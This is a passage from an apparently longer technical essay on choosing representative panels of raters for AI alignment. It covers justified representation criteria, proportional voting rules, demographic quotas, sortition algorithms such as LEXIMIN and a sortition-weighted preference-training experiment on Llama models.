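Developers don't usually choose raters by popularity either. They recruit people who are available, speak the right language and accept the pay, and these traits may correlate with opinions. The next table keeps the 100 stakeholders and their three camps but changes who is willing to serve. Everyone still approves all the candidates from their own camp, and the developer draws five of the fifteen candidates at random.

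| Candidates from A, B and C | Panels that satisfy JR |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2,250 (75%) |
| 9, 4, 2 | 1,374 (46%) |
| 12, 2, 1 | 506 (17%) |
| 13, 2, 0 | 1,716 (57%) |
| 15, 0, 0 | 3,003 (100%) |

A random panel becomes much more likely to fail justified representation as camp A's share of the candidate pool grows. With twelve candidates from A, two from B and one from C, five panels in six leave out a camp that has a claim to representation. How closely this matches real recruitment is unknown, but a high JR-fraction in a balanced pool is little evidence of a high one in a lopsided pool.

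The last two rows show the opposite danger, that more panels can qualify when the candidate pool leaves out a camp. When camp C's only candidate withdraws and someone from camp A joins instead, JR no longer requires panels to represent camp C, and the JR-fraction rises from 17% to 57%. When all fifteen candidates come from camp A, every panel qualifies, even though half of the stakeholders approve of nobody in the pool.

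## How should one choose among the panels that qualify?

In the three-camp example, 2,250 panels satisfy justified representation (JR), and they differ in ways that would matter to the stakeholders.

| Members from A, B and C | Panels of this kind | Total approvals | Camp with a majority of seats | Satisfies EJR+? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 250 | 200 | A | Yes |
| 2, 2, 1 | 500 | 180 | None | Yes |
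| 2, 1, 2 | 500 | 170 | None | Yes |
| 1, 3, 1 | 250 | 160 | B | No |
| 1, 2, 2 | 500 | 150 | None | No |
| 1, 1, 3 | 250 | 140 | C | No |

All the qualifying panels give every stakeholder a representative, but some give a majority to camp A, some to camp B, and some even to camp C, which has only a fifth of the population. *An Experimental View on Committees Providing Justified Representation* calls for criteria beyond JR, PJR and EJR because these leave "too many, too varied committees to choose from".

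### How much qualifying panels differ

Bredereck and colleagues found that with coin-flip ballots, JR panels range from poor to nearly the best possible on coverage and total approvals. Chamberlin–Courant, PAV and Phragmén's sequential rule choose panels near the top of that range.

The pattern was the same for voters on a line and in a square, and it held in 60 repetitions, some with slightly different settings. It also held when voters approved about 25 candidates each instead of ten. Bredereck and colleagues suspect that EJR panels vary about as widely as JR panels.

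A developer who uses one of these rules therefore probably gets a good panel on these two measures without a separate search.

### What the organiser is free to decide

Qualifying panels vary so much because a few members are often enough to satisfy JR, and anyone can fill the other seats. In their study of justifying groups, Elkind and colleagues simulated 32,000 elections with ten seats, and the smallest group that satisfied JR had more than five members in only one of them. In the others, a developer could satisfy JR with five people and give the remaining five seats to whomever it liked. It would then need only one ally among the first five to control a majority. Real ballots may leave fewer seats free, and if five equal camps compete for five seats, no seats are free.

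Bredereck and colleagues prove that every candidate with at least one supporter belongs to some JR panel, so requiring JR can't by itself keep such a person off the panel. They prove the same for PJR and EJR, and Boehmer and colleagues note that it also holds for EJR+. A qualifying panel that includes two given candidates may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete for JR.

The developer could use the free seats for people who speak more languages or know more about elections. It could also use them to get the chatbot it wants. If it preferred camp B's answers on political controversies, it could seat one A member, three B members and one C member and truthfully announce that the panel satisfies JR. EJR+ would rule out that panel, but the developer could still pick the individuals in each camp whose views are closest to its own. Everyone in a camp approves all five of its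 candidates, so the ballots give no reason to prefer one of them to another, and nobody could object to the choice, even under core stability.

Announcing a voting rule before anyone votes can limit this freedom, depending on the rule. In the running example, Chamberlin–Courant gives all 2,250 JR panels the same score, so committing to it would leave the developer as free as before. PAV narrows the choice to the 250 panels with three A members, one B member and one C member, which tie. The developer therefore also has to announce how it will break ties, perhaps by a list of further criteria followed by a lottery. It should fix the electorate, the pool of candidates and the number of seats at the same time, because changing any of them can change which panels qualify.

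This works less well if the developer can already guess the ballots. A company that has polled its users could predict which rule would favour the camp it prefers. It would be more convincing if the stakeholders, or somebody independent of the company, chose the rule.

### What representation costs in approvals

One natural second criterion is popularity. The most popular JR panels in the example have 200 approvals each, while a panel of five A members would have 250. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Justified Representation*, call the ratio of the larger total to the smaller the price of JR, which is 1.25 here. They prove that for large panels it can reach about $\sqrt{k}/2$ but cannot be much higher.

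A loss of this size can arise when a small group agrees on many candidates. Suppose 250 voters fill 25 seats, so the quota is 10. Fifty voters approve the same 25 candidates, and the other 200 form 20 groups of ten, each of which approves one candidate of its own.

| Panel | Total approvals | Voters represented |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 most approved candidates | 1,250 | 50 |
| The most approved JR panel | 450 | 250 |

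The price is about 2.8, a little above $\sqrt{25}/2 = 2.5$.

To see why requiring JR can't reduce total approval much further, suppose the developer runs the greedy procedure until JR is satisfied and then fills the free seats with the most approved candidates. If about $2\sqrt{k}$ seats are free, the panel contains roughly the $2\sqrt{k}$ most popular candidates, who together receive at least $2/\sqrt{k}$ of the highest possible total approval. If fewer seats are free, the procedure used almost every seat, and each pick covered at least $n/k$ new voters. That leaves too few voters for any one candidate to be very popular, which limits the highest possible total.

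But a large loss in total approvals is a weak argument against JR. In the election above, all 1,250 approvals come from 50 people with 25 representatives each. The total counts someone's twenty-fifth representative as heavily as another person's first. Popularity is more useful for choosing between panels once everyone with a claim has a representative, particularly if the panel will need broad acceptance.

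Requiring JR does not lower the maximum coverage, because Chamberlin–Courant maximises coverage and always satisfies JR. For large panels, Elkind and colleagues prove that some JR panel comes close to the $\sqrt{k}/2$ bound on approvals while representing nearly three-quarters as many people as the panel with the highest coverage, so a developer who cares about both measures can get a guarantee on each.

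The figure of three-quarters comes from dividing the seats. If the greedy procedure uses a share $\alpha$ of them, its picks cover at least a share $\alpha$ of the voters. The other seats can cover about a share $1-\alpha$ of the people whom the best panel would represent and who still have nobody. The total is at least

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)^2$$

of the best coverage, which is lowest at $\alpha = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. The developer also has to set aside about $2\sqrt{k}$ seats for the most approved candidates, but they make up a negligible share of a very large panel.

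Finding the JR panel with the most approvals is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to come much closer to that maximum than the greedy method does. With five seats and fifteen candidates, though, a computer can compare all the panels. The worst cases also appear to be unusual. In simulations with three standard models of ballots, Elkind and colleagues found JR panels close to the best available combinations of approvals and coverage. Their evidence is stronger than Bredereck and colleagues' because they sampled many elections from each model.

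### What a stronger condition costs

In the running example, EJR+ improves the range of choices by removing the three least popular kinds of panel, including those that give camp B or camp C a majority. The remaining panels still represent everyone.

But conditions that guarantee large groups several seats can also leave small groups with none. Suppose 180 voters fill ten seats, so the quota is 18. Ninety voters approve the same five candidates, and the other ninety form nine groups of ten, each with its own candidate. Chamberlin–Courant seats one of the five popular candidates and all nine of the others, so everyone is represented. EJR requires all five popular candidates, because ninety voters make up five quotas. The remaining five seats can represent only five of the small groups, so 40 voters lose their only representative while 90 gain four more each.

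The loss of coverage here is 22%. Elkind and colleagues prove that some EJR panel always has at least three-quarters of the best possible coverage, so the loss need never exceed 25%. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on whether the panel makes decisions by voting or only has to notice problems.

### Diversity and demographic balance

Lindeboom and colleagues treat coverage as a measure of diversity in online deliberation, where the "panel" is a short list of comments. They want diversity for much the same reasons as Chingoma and colleagues (inclusion, trust and better judgements), and add that participants who see their views taken into account may take part again. These reasons apply fairly well to a panel of raters who discuss their judgements, but less well to one whose members label responses alone.

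A developer may also want balance on traits that the ballots don't record, such as gender, age or country. Lindeboom and colleagues set minimum and maximum numbers of members from each category and maximise coverage within those limits. With the limits, the usual greedy method guarantees only half of the best possible coverage, down from about 63% without them. A method that repeatedly improves the panel by swapping members keeps the 63% guarantee.

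With limits such as quotas for gender or country, even the panel with the greatest coverage may fail JR. The proof that Chamberlin–Courant satisfies JR depends on replacing a member with an outsider who has many uncovered supporters, and a quota can rule out that replacement. The developer therefore has to impose JR as a separate requirement.

The two requirements can conflict. In a small version of an example from Elkind and colleagues, six voters fill six seats, so every voter is entitled to a representative. Five each approve a different man and nobody else, and the sixth approves five women. Every JR panel therefore has five men and one woman. The conflict can't get worse than this, because some JR panel has at least one man and one woman whenever some voter approves a man and some voter approves a woman. But it is NP-hard even to distinguish elections that have a perfectly balanced JR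 panel from those in which every JR panel is heavily skewed.

A small justifying group avoids most of the difficulty. If five people satisfy JR for a panel of ten, the developer can use the other five seats to balance the panel exactly, whatever the gender of the first five, as long as there are enough male and female candidates. The practical question is whether a fast method can find such a group.

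Elkind and colleagues compared two procedures. One is the familiar greedy procedure. The other, GreedyCandidate, calculates how far each candidate's number of uncovered supporters exceeds the maximum that JR allows, and picks the candidate who most reduces the sum of these excesses. In the nine-voter election where the first procedure picks a and then b, although c alone would be enough, a and b each have three supporters and JR allows two, so the excesses add up to 2. Picking a would reduce the sum to 1. Picking c removes one uncovered supporter from both a and b and reduces the sum to 0, so GreedyCandidate picks c and stops.

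In the worst case, the greedy procedure's group can be up to $\sqrt{2n}$ times as large as necessary, while GreedyCandidate's is at most $\ln(mn)+1$ times as large. With 100 voters and 100 candidates, these factors are about 14 and 10, so neither bound is useful for a ten-seat panel. In simulations, the greedy procedure needed on average less than one member more than the minimum, and GreedyCandidate at most 1.3 more. Both usually found groups of five or fewer. The main exception was elections where voters were placed on a line and approved about eleven candidates each. In these, the greedy procedure needed more than five members in 84 of 200 elections and GreedyCandidate in 75.

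Panels with the same gender balance can also differ politically. Suppose all the candidates from camps A and B are men and all those from camp C are women. A panel with two A members, one B member and two C members has three men and two women. One with one A member, one B member and three C members has two men and three women. Both panels are equally balanced and satisfy JR, but the second gives camp C, a fifth of the stakeholders, a majority. A developer who sets a gender rule should apply EJR+ first if the panel will make decisions by voting.

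### Links between opposed groups

Panels can also differ in whether they separate the stakeholders or connect them. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (Dong, Bullinger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four voters and four seats.

| Candidates | Approved by |
|---|---|
| c₁ and c₃ | Voters 1 and 3 |
| c₂ and c₄ | Voters 2 and 4 |
| b₁ | Voters 1 and 2 |
| b₂ | Voters 3 and 4 |

Every voter has two representatives whether the winners are c₁ to c₄ or c₁, c₂, b₁ and b₂. With the first panel, the voters split into two pairs that have no representative in common. With the second, shared representatives link all four voters in a ring. Standard rules such as PAV and Phragmén's don't distinguish between these panels.

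Dong and colleagues propose two measures. The first counts pairs of voters who approve the same panel member. The second also counts pairs joined through a chain of other voters. In the three-camp example, nobody approves anyone from another camp, so all JR panels have the same score and neither measure helps to choose among them. But suppose that 15 people in camp A and 15 in camp B approve a sixteenth candidate, who takes the one seat that EJR+ leaves free.

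| Who takes the free seat | Pairs who share a representative | Pairs joined by a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Another candidate from one of the camps | 1,850 | 1,850 |
| The candidate with support in A and B | 2,075 | 3,350 |

The new member directly links only 225 pairs of people across the two camps, but those links connect everyone in A to everyone in B, directly or indirectly. Choosing this member instead of a third A member loses at most 20 approvals, since the A member would have 50 supporters and the new member has 30.

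In the worst case, such links conflict sharply with representation. Dong and colleagues prove that a rule guaranteeing a share $\alpha$ of the largest possible number of direct links can guarantee at most a share $1-\alpha$ of EJR. A rule that guarantees half of EJR, for instance, is only guaranteed to protect groups at least twice the usual size. The same limit applies to JR. Developers can reach it by filling half the seats with a proportional rule and half with whoever adds the most links. The possible guarantees are worse for links through chains. The elections behind these proofs are extreme, and Dong and colleagues think that much better combinations may be possible with real ballots.

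The measures count a link between two people who already agree as much as a link between opponents, which is a weakness for bridging camps. In 1,225 of the 1,850 pairs in the table, both people belong to camp A. A developer who wants a panel that bridges camps might do better to count only pairs who otherwise approve few of the same candidates, though the proofs don't cover that measure. Also, a representative whom both sides accept won't necessarily bring them to agree on any particular response.

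### Popular candidates and indispensable ones

Total approvals measure how many people accept a candidate, but not how much the panel's representativeness depends on that candidate. Boehmer and colleagues propose two measures of this dependence. A candidate's *prevalence* is the share of qualifying panels that include them. Their *power index* is the number of qualifying panels that would stop qualifying if the candidate left without being replaced.

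These measures can reverse the ranking of panels by approvals. In the lopsided pool, for example, camp A has twelve candidates, camp B two and camp C one, so 506 panels satisfy JR.

| Candidate | Approvals | Prevalence | Power index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each A candidate | 50 | 24% | 0 |
| Each B candidate | 30 | 57% | 220 |
| The C candidate | 20 | 100% | 506 |

In Boehmer and colleagues' data from votes on local spending projects, the correlation between approvals and prevalence averaged 0.65 for EJR+, well above the 0.22 for JR but far from perfect. The Method of Equal Shares, with Phragmén's sequential rule filling any leftover seats, often chose more than 90% of the projects with the most approvals and noticeably fewer of those with the highest prevalence. Sequential PAV and Phragmén's rule behaved similarly. Half of all projects won in these elections, so even a random selection would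 have included about half of the most approved ones, but the rules still clearly tended to select them.

Someone who adopts the Method of Equal Shares also adopts a preference for widely approved candidates among the proportional panels. The method's selections still satisfy EJR+, so this preference is not a failure of proportionality. It seems reasonable for a panel that needs public acceptance, but a developer who wants unusual perspectives might choose differently. Boehmer and colleagues suggest research on maximising a chosen objective directly, with proportionality as a constraint.

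Prevalence would be an odd objective to maximise. The C candidate is indispensable because nobody else from the camp is standing, and might still do the job badly. The measure is more useful for planning. If one person appears in every qualifying panel, the developer should look for a second candidate with similar support in case the first falls ill or resigns.

### How close a panel comes to failing

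JR is a pass-or-fail test, so it treats a panel that barely passes like one that passes easily. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, replace it with a number. For approval ballots, a panel's *JR value* is

$$\alpha(W) = \frac{k}{n}\,\max_{c \notin W} s(c),$$

where $s(c)$ is the count from the quick test for JR. The value is the size of the largest unrepresented group that agrees on a candidate, measured in quotas. A panel passes JR if its value is below 1.

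A panel of five A members has a value of 1.5 in the running example, because the 30 people in camp B could all have had a representative. The value is most useful for comparing panels that pass. In the election with five groups of 19 and five people who each support a different candidate, the panel that represents only those five people has a value of 0.95, while the panel that represents the five groups has a value of 0.05.

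De and colleagues also extend the measure to graded preferences. A group has a complaint if, for some level, every member rates an excluded option above it and no member rates any chosen option above it. The only levels that need checking are each person's rating of their favourite chosen option. A faster version sorts the ratings first and takes time roughly proportional to $mn\log n$. Using graded preferences avoids the arbitrary cut-off that a developer would need to infer approvals from shared answers.

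De and colleagues applied the measure to 12 sessions of deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss policy in small groups and submit questions for a panel of experts. Eight sessions concerned US democratic reform. The other four came from forums on AI chatbots and AI agents that Meta held in 2023 and 2024 with participants from several countries. The experts had time for only a few questions, so a moderator picked about 5 to 15. De and colleagues compared the moderator's choices with several alternatives.

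| How the questions were chosen | Sessions with a JR value below 1 | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| By the moderator | 6 of 12 | 0.74 to 2.23 |
| At random (average of 100 draws) | 0 of 12 | 1.08 to 1.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average of 100 lists) | 9 of 12 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| Written by GPT-4o (best of 100 lists) | 12 of 12 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
| The submitted questions with the lowest JR value | 12 of 12 | 0.24 to 0.53 |

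Half of the moderators' lists failed JR, and in three sessions the moderator's list did worse than the average random list. The worst, with a value of 2.23, came from a session on AI chatbots with 293 submitted questions and 11 places. About 60 of those submissions were closer to the same unasked question than to any question the experts heard. GPT-4o's average list beat the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions. GPT-4o's best list did better than the best selection of submitted questions in three sessions, all on democratic reform, and worse in six, including all four on AI.

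These results depend on guesses about what people wanted. De and colleagues treated each submitted question as one voter, and estimated its author's interest in any other question from how similar a language model rated the two texts. On a public collection of question pairs, this kind of similarity distinguished duplicates from non-duplicates fairly well, but nobody asked the participants whether they felt represented. The last two rows also have an advantage because the researchers selected those lists for their low JR values. The optimised selections still satisfied JR when the researchers measured similarity with a different language model. Moderators may also have had other aims, such as choosing questions that experts could answer clearly.

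The audit is the closest thing to a real test of JR in a consultation about AI, although it assessed a set of questions for experts, not a set of people with a say over a model. Its method would transfer easily to rater panels. A developer could publish the JR value of its existing panel, even if nobody elected it, and compare that with the best value available from the same pool.

### How many members of each group have a representative

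Tao, Zhang and Zhou define a similar measure in *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization*. A panel's *JR degree* is the smallest number of represented people in any cohesive group that reaches the quota. JR requires a degree of at least 1. A panel has the highest possible degree, the quota rounded up, when everyone in every such group has a representative.

This addresses the case in which a whole group loses its claim to representation because one member already has a representative. If a single member of camp C approves an A candidate on the panel and the other 19 have no representative, the degree is 1. If a C candidate joins the panel and camps A and B each keep at least one panel member, the degree is 20.

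For approval ballots, the two measures are closely related. The worst-off group of 20 contains as many unrepresented people as possible, so the JR degree depends on the excluded candidates who have at least a quota of supporters. It equals the quota minus the largest number of uncovered supporters that any of these candidates has. The JR value also counts candidates with less support, so a developer can use it to detect a united but unrepresented group of 19, which the JR degree leaves out.

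The greedy procedure gives a modest guarantee if it continues until every seat is full. If an excluded candidate has $u$ uncovered supporters at the end, every pick covered at least $u$ new voters, and the first covered at least $n/k$. These voters and the $u$ uncovered supporters are all different people, so $n/k + (k-1)u + u \le n$. Therefore $u$ is at most $n/k - n/k^2$, and the JR degree is at least $n/k^2$. With 100 stakeholders and five seats, at least four people in every group of 20 with a common candidate have a representative. Tao and colleagues prove that doing much better than this method in every election is NP-hard. For a small panel, a developer can find the best degree by trying every possible panel.

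Raising the JR degree can mean choosing a panel with fewer approvals. Tao and colleagues describe an election with nine voters and three seats. The most approved panel has 18 approvals, but it gives six voters three representatives each and the other three voters none. Another panel has 15 approvals and gives every voter at least one representative.

The JR value and the JR degree both count someone with one representative as fully represented, so neither shows when a large camp has too few seats. Tao and colleagues address this with an EJR degree, which counts the people in each group who have as many representatives as the group is owed. But in some elections, every panel with the best EJR degree has a very poor JR degree, and the reverse is also true. A developer again has to decide whether giving more people a first representative matters more than giving large groups their share.

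### Matching the criteria to the panel's job

The choice depends on which of Coyne's three roles the panel has. If it exercises authority, each seat is a share of power, so EJR+ or the core should be the first criterion. Popularity is a sensible next criterion because people are more likely to accept decisions from members they approved. A member whom several camps accept could also be valuable, particularly when no camp has a majority. The developer's own preferences should not be a criterion. Free seats are the main danger when a panel has authority, and the case for fixing every step in advance is strongest there.

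Coverage and a low JR value are better guides than proportional seats when a panel supplies evidence about harms. The developer can reasonably add people with relevant experience, including some whom few stakeholders know about. But it shouldn't choose witnesses because they agree with it, since that would defeat the purpose of asking them. If the evidence concerns what a community thinks, a large weighted sample would usually be more accurate than any panel of five.

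If a panel exists only to extend the designers' judgement, its members only need to agree with the designers, and the panel doesn't have to meet any of these criteria. Electing such a panel would mislead voters about what their votes could achieve. The same objection applies to a mixed panel, where a few elected members satisfy JR and the developer fills the other seats with people who share its views. The developer would be presenting the panel as an authority when most of its members were there to extend the developer's judgement.

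## Would drawing the panel by lot be fairer?

A random draw would stop a developer from filling a panel's free seats with people who share its views. It would also give everyone in the draw a chance to serve, which no condition on the finished panel can do.

*Sortition* is the random selection of decision-makers. Its best-known use today is in citizens' assemblies, where randomly chosen members of the public study a policy question and recommend what to do. Two such assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. A developer using sortition would draw members directly from the population, so it would need no list of candidates or ballots.

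### Quotas and unequal chances

If everyone agreed to serve, a developer could draw $k$ people from $n$ stakeholders, and each would have a chance of $k/n$. In practice most people decline. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, describe the usual procedure. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, those who accept form a pool of volunteers, and an algorithm draws the panel from the pool. Some groups, such as university graduates, accept more often than others, so organisers set demographic quotas, for example 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. (These are separate from the quota $n/k$ in justified representation.)

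Demographic quotas usually make equal chances impossible. If a pool has 15 graduates and five non-graduates, and the panel needs two of each, a graduate has a 13% chance of serving and a non-graduate 40%. Flanigan and colleagues developed an algorithm called LEXIMIN that can limit this inequality. Among all lotteries over panels that meet the quotas, it picks the one that gives the least likely volunteer the highest possible chance. If several lotteries tie, it maximizes the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on.

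Suppose a panel of two needs one woman and one man, and also one younger and one older person. The pool has seven volunteers, and seven possible pairs meet the quotas. Six of these combine a younger woman with an older man, and the seventh combines the only older woman with the only younger man.

| Volunteers | Chance if all seven pairs are equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Two younger women | 43% each | 37.5% each |
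| Three older men | 29% each | 25% each |
| One older woman | 14% | 25% |
| One younger man | 14% | 25% |

If the draw produces one of the first six pairs with probability $q$, each older man has a $q/3$ chance of being drawn and the older woman has a $1-q$ chance. The smaller of these two chances is largest when they are equal, at $q = 3/4$.

In real assemblies, LEXIMIN greatly raised the lowest chances of selection. In one, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The previous algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

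LEXIMIN raises low chances without regard for high ones, which leaves it open to manipulation, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains. A volunteer who lies about their age or education to join a scarce group may gain a very high chance of a seat. LEXIMIN also controls only individuals' chances, so its lottery can use very few of the possible panels. In the example, a lottery over five of the seven pairs is enough to produce the right-hand column, and the people in each of the other two pairs would then never serve together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes every panel meeting the quotas equally likely, as in the middle column. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems, though it gives less equal chances than LEXIMIN.

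### A chance before the draw or a seat after it

A lottery gives people a chance of a seat but doesn't guarantee that the resulting panel satisfies JR. If a developer drew five of the 100 stakeholders in the three-camp example at random, camps A, B and C would receive on average 2.5, 1.5 and 1 seats, in proportion to their sizes. But camp C would have no member on 32% of panels. Assuming that stakeholders would approve anyone from their own camp, about 48% of panels would fail JR because at least one camp was missing.

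Larger panels help groups of a fixed size. A group that makes up a tenth of a large population has no member on a random panel of ten with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

If a panel of 145 is drawn by lot, the probability that it includes nobody from a group making up 10% of the population is $0.9^{145}$, or about one in four million. A developer who can afford 145 raters therefore hardly needs justified representation to protect a group of that size.

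JR protects smaller groups as the panel grows, however. With 145 seats, a group needs less than 0.7% of the population to reach the quota. The chance that a random panel misses a group exactly at the quota is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k,$$

which is 33% for five seats, 35% for ten and 37% for 145. It never falls as the panel gets larger. On a large panel, a group needs about three times the quota before its chance of being missed drops to 5%.

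On the other hand, a lottery gives groups that JR doesn't protect a chance of serving. The five people whose legal status is in dispute have no claim under JR on a five-member panel, but with a simple draw there is a 23% chance that at least one of them serves.

### Meeting every demographic quota and missing a camp

Demographic quotas reduce the risk of missing a camp only if the camps differ demographically. Suppose the 100 stakeholders live in five regions, with ten women and ten men in each. Every region has ten people from camp A, six from camp B and four from camp C, and half of each camp's members in each region are women. The developer requires one panel member from each region, two or three of them women.

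A panel of three A members and two B members can meet all these quotas and match the population's demographics perfectly. But it fails JR, because the 20 people in camp C accept none of its members. Four in 20 people in every region belong to camp C, and the share is the same for each gender, so a draw that meets the quotas includes nobody from the camp with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%, compared with 32% without quotas.

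If all of camp C lived in one region, the regional quota would guarantee it a seat. Demographic quotas therefore help most when the chosen categories predict people's values well. Adding more categories soon becomes impractical. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) also points out that separate quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee a proportional number of young women.

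The fairness of a lottery also depends on its algorithm. De Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked how often panels met the missing quotas by chance. Their method did better than LEXIMIN and similar algorithms, mainly because those algorithms had no chance of meeting the quotas for a fair number of the removed features. A political outlook that nobody recorded also has no quota, so a lottery with few possible panels could always leave out the people who share it.

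### Training a model on a panel drawn by lot

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether sortition changes how a trained model behaves. They used PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models in which raters scored the responses and gave unusually detailed information about themselves. After cleaning, the dataset contained 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people.

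Sana and colleagues set quotas to match the panel to US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share had to be within 10% of its target (45 to 55% for a target of 50%), except that answers such as "Other" and "Prefer not to say" had no limits. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

They used LEXIMIN's lottery in two ways. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' 5,737 comparisons. For the "Soft Panel", they kept all the raters but weighted each by their probability $\pi_i$ of being drawn. In both cases a rater who made many comparisons counted no more than one who made few. If $L_i$ is the average training loss on rater $i$'s comparisons, then averaging the Hard Panel's loss over all possible draws gives

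$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i\right]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i,$$

where $S$ is the panel drawn. The right side is the loss that the Soft Panel minimises, so it amounts to training on an average over every panel the lottery might produce.

The comparison also included a model trained on all the data without weighting it, one trained on PRISM's representative sample of 230 US raters, and the original model with no further training. All were versions of Meta's Llama with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Training used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to fit raters' preferences between responses without a separate reward model.

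To judge the results, Sana and colleagues used a 75-clause constitution from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 broadly representative US adults proposed and voted on rules for an AI system. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, in random order, for 15,000 rankings per model size. The table gives the average number of rival answers, out of four, that each model's answer beat.

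| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No further training | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The ranking is the same at every model size. Among the largest models, the Hard Panel's answer beat the answer from the model trained on all raters 62% of the time, and the Soft Panel's answer beat it 52% of the time.

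The Hard Panel's lead is hard to interpret. If it came from demographic balance, the Soft Panel should have shared most of that lead, since the Soft Panel aims at the average of all such panels. Dataset size is another possible cause, because every model trained for the same number of steps, which meant two passes over the full dataset but about 20 over the Hard Panel's comparisons and 12 over the US sample's. The two smallest datasets produced the two best models. Sana and colleagues retrained those two models for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as the other models', and the ranking stayed the same with slightly smaller gaps. But none of the five models was trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would have been the most direct check.

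They also drew only one panel. Their confidence intervals cover variation in the rankings but not how results might differ with another draw. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. They used a language model for all the judging.

The Soft Panel's advantage over the unweighted model is more informative because both learned from the same comparisons, but it is small. Part of it may come from giving each rater equal weight, which the unweighted model didn't do. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that changing whose judgements count changes the model, but weak evidence about how much demographic balance contributes. The experiment can't show how sortition compares with JR, because PRISM's raters never said whom they would accept as a representative. Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

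### Drawing lots among proportional panels

A developer with approval ballots could combine the two ideas by holding a lottery among proportional panels. Making every proportional panel equally likely would leave the developer no discretion over the free seats, but in the three-camp example it would not give the camps their shares even on average.

| Lottery | Average seats for A | For B | For C |
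|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,250 JR panels equally likely | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| All 1,250 EJR+ panels equally likely | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Equal Shares with a lottery for the last seat | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Each camp has five candidates and JR guarantees each camp one seat, so the first lottery treats the camps alike even though camp A has half of the stakeholders.

The last row uses a method from *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (Aziz, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It begins with the Method of Equal Shares, where each stakeholder has 0.05 to spend and a seat costs 1. Camp A buys two seats, and camps B and C buy one each. Camps A and B then each have 0.5 left, too little for another seat. Voters spend what remains on further candidates they approve, and the amount each candidate receives is their probability of winning a seat. The fifth seat therefore goes to camp A or camp B with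 equal probability.

Every panel the lottery can produce includes the four people already elected, so all of them satisfy EJR+. Before the draw, any group $S$ whose members cast the same ballot $A$ can expect at least

$$\min\left\{|S|\,\frac{k}{n},\ |A|\right\}$$

representatives on average. There is also a weaker guarantee for groups whose ballots differ.

This softens the sharp cut-off at the quota. If camp C lost one member to camp B, its other 19 members could still give a candidate a 95% chance of a seat by all backing the same person. Five people could give a candidate of their own a 25% chance.

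But a lottery is not always better than choosing carefully. In an example from the same paper, ten voters fill four seats. Eight approve the same four candidates, and the other two approve only a fifth. A panel of three of the four popular candidates and the fifth represents everyone and satisfies EJR. The lottery would elect such a panel only 80% of the time, and the rest of the time the two voters would have no one they approve of on the panel.

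The odds also don't determine which candidates win together. Suppose camp C's 20 members each approve just one candidate, and each of the camp's five candidates has four supporters. Each candidate then has a 20% chance of a seat, so the camp gets one seat on average. But a lottery with these odds could give the camp two seats half of the time and none the other half.

*Systematic rounding*, an old technique from statistics, prevents this if the developer can put similar candidates next to each other. It gives each candidate a segment as long as their probability of being elected and lays the segments end to end on a line of length $k$. It then picks a random starting point in the first unit and elects the candidates at that point and at every whole unit after it. The five C candidates together occupy exactly one unit, so one of them always wins. Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026)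 prove in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* that no other method always gives every stretch of the line a number of seats equal to its total probability, rounded up or down. If the candidates lie on a scale such as left to right, and every voter approves an unbroken stretch of it, the developer can start from probabilities in the core, and systematic rounding will then always produce a panel in the core.

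Making a lottery fair before the draw can conflict with guaranteeing that every panel it might select is fair. Suzuki and Vollen (2024), in *Maximum Flow is Fair*, strengthened the guarantees before the draw while keeping strong ones for every panel. But Avramidis and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Jin and others that in some elections, for any lottery over JR panels, another lottery would give every voter more representatives on average. A developer who insists that every possible panel satisfy JR may have to give up those extra representatives.

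These lotteries treat voters equally, but they don't give everyone who wants to serve the same chance of a seat. If the Method of Equal Shares breaks ties at random, each A candidate in the running example has a 50% chance and each C candidate has a 20% chance. Someone who values sortition because it gives everyone an equal chance to serve would still object.

### Equal chances when people are points in a space

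Ebadian and Micha (2025), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, keep every stakeholder's chance of selection at exactly $k/n$ and still make every panel roughly proportional. Their method needs no ballots, but it needs a distance between each pair of stakeholders, where a smaller distance means that one represents the other better.

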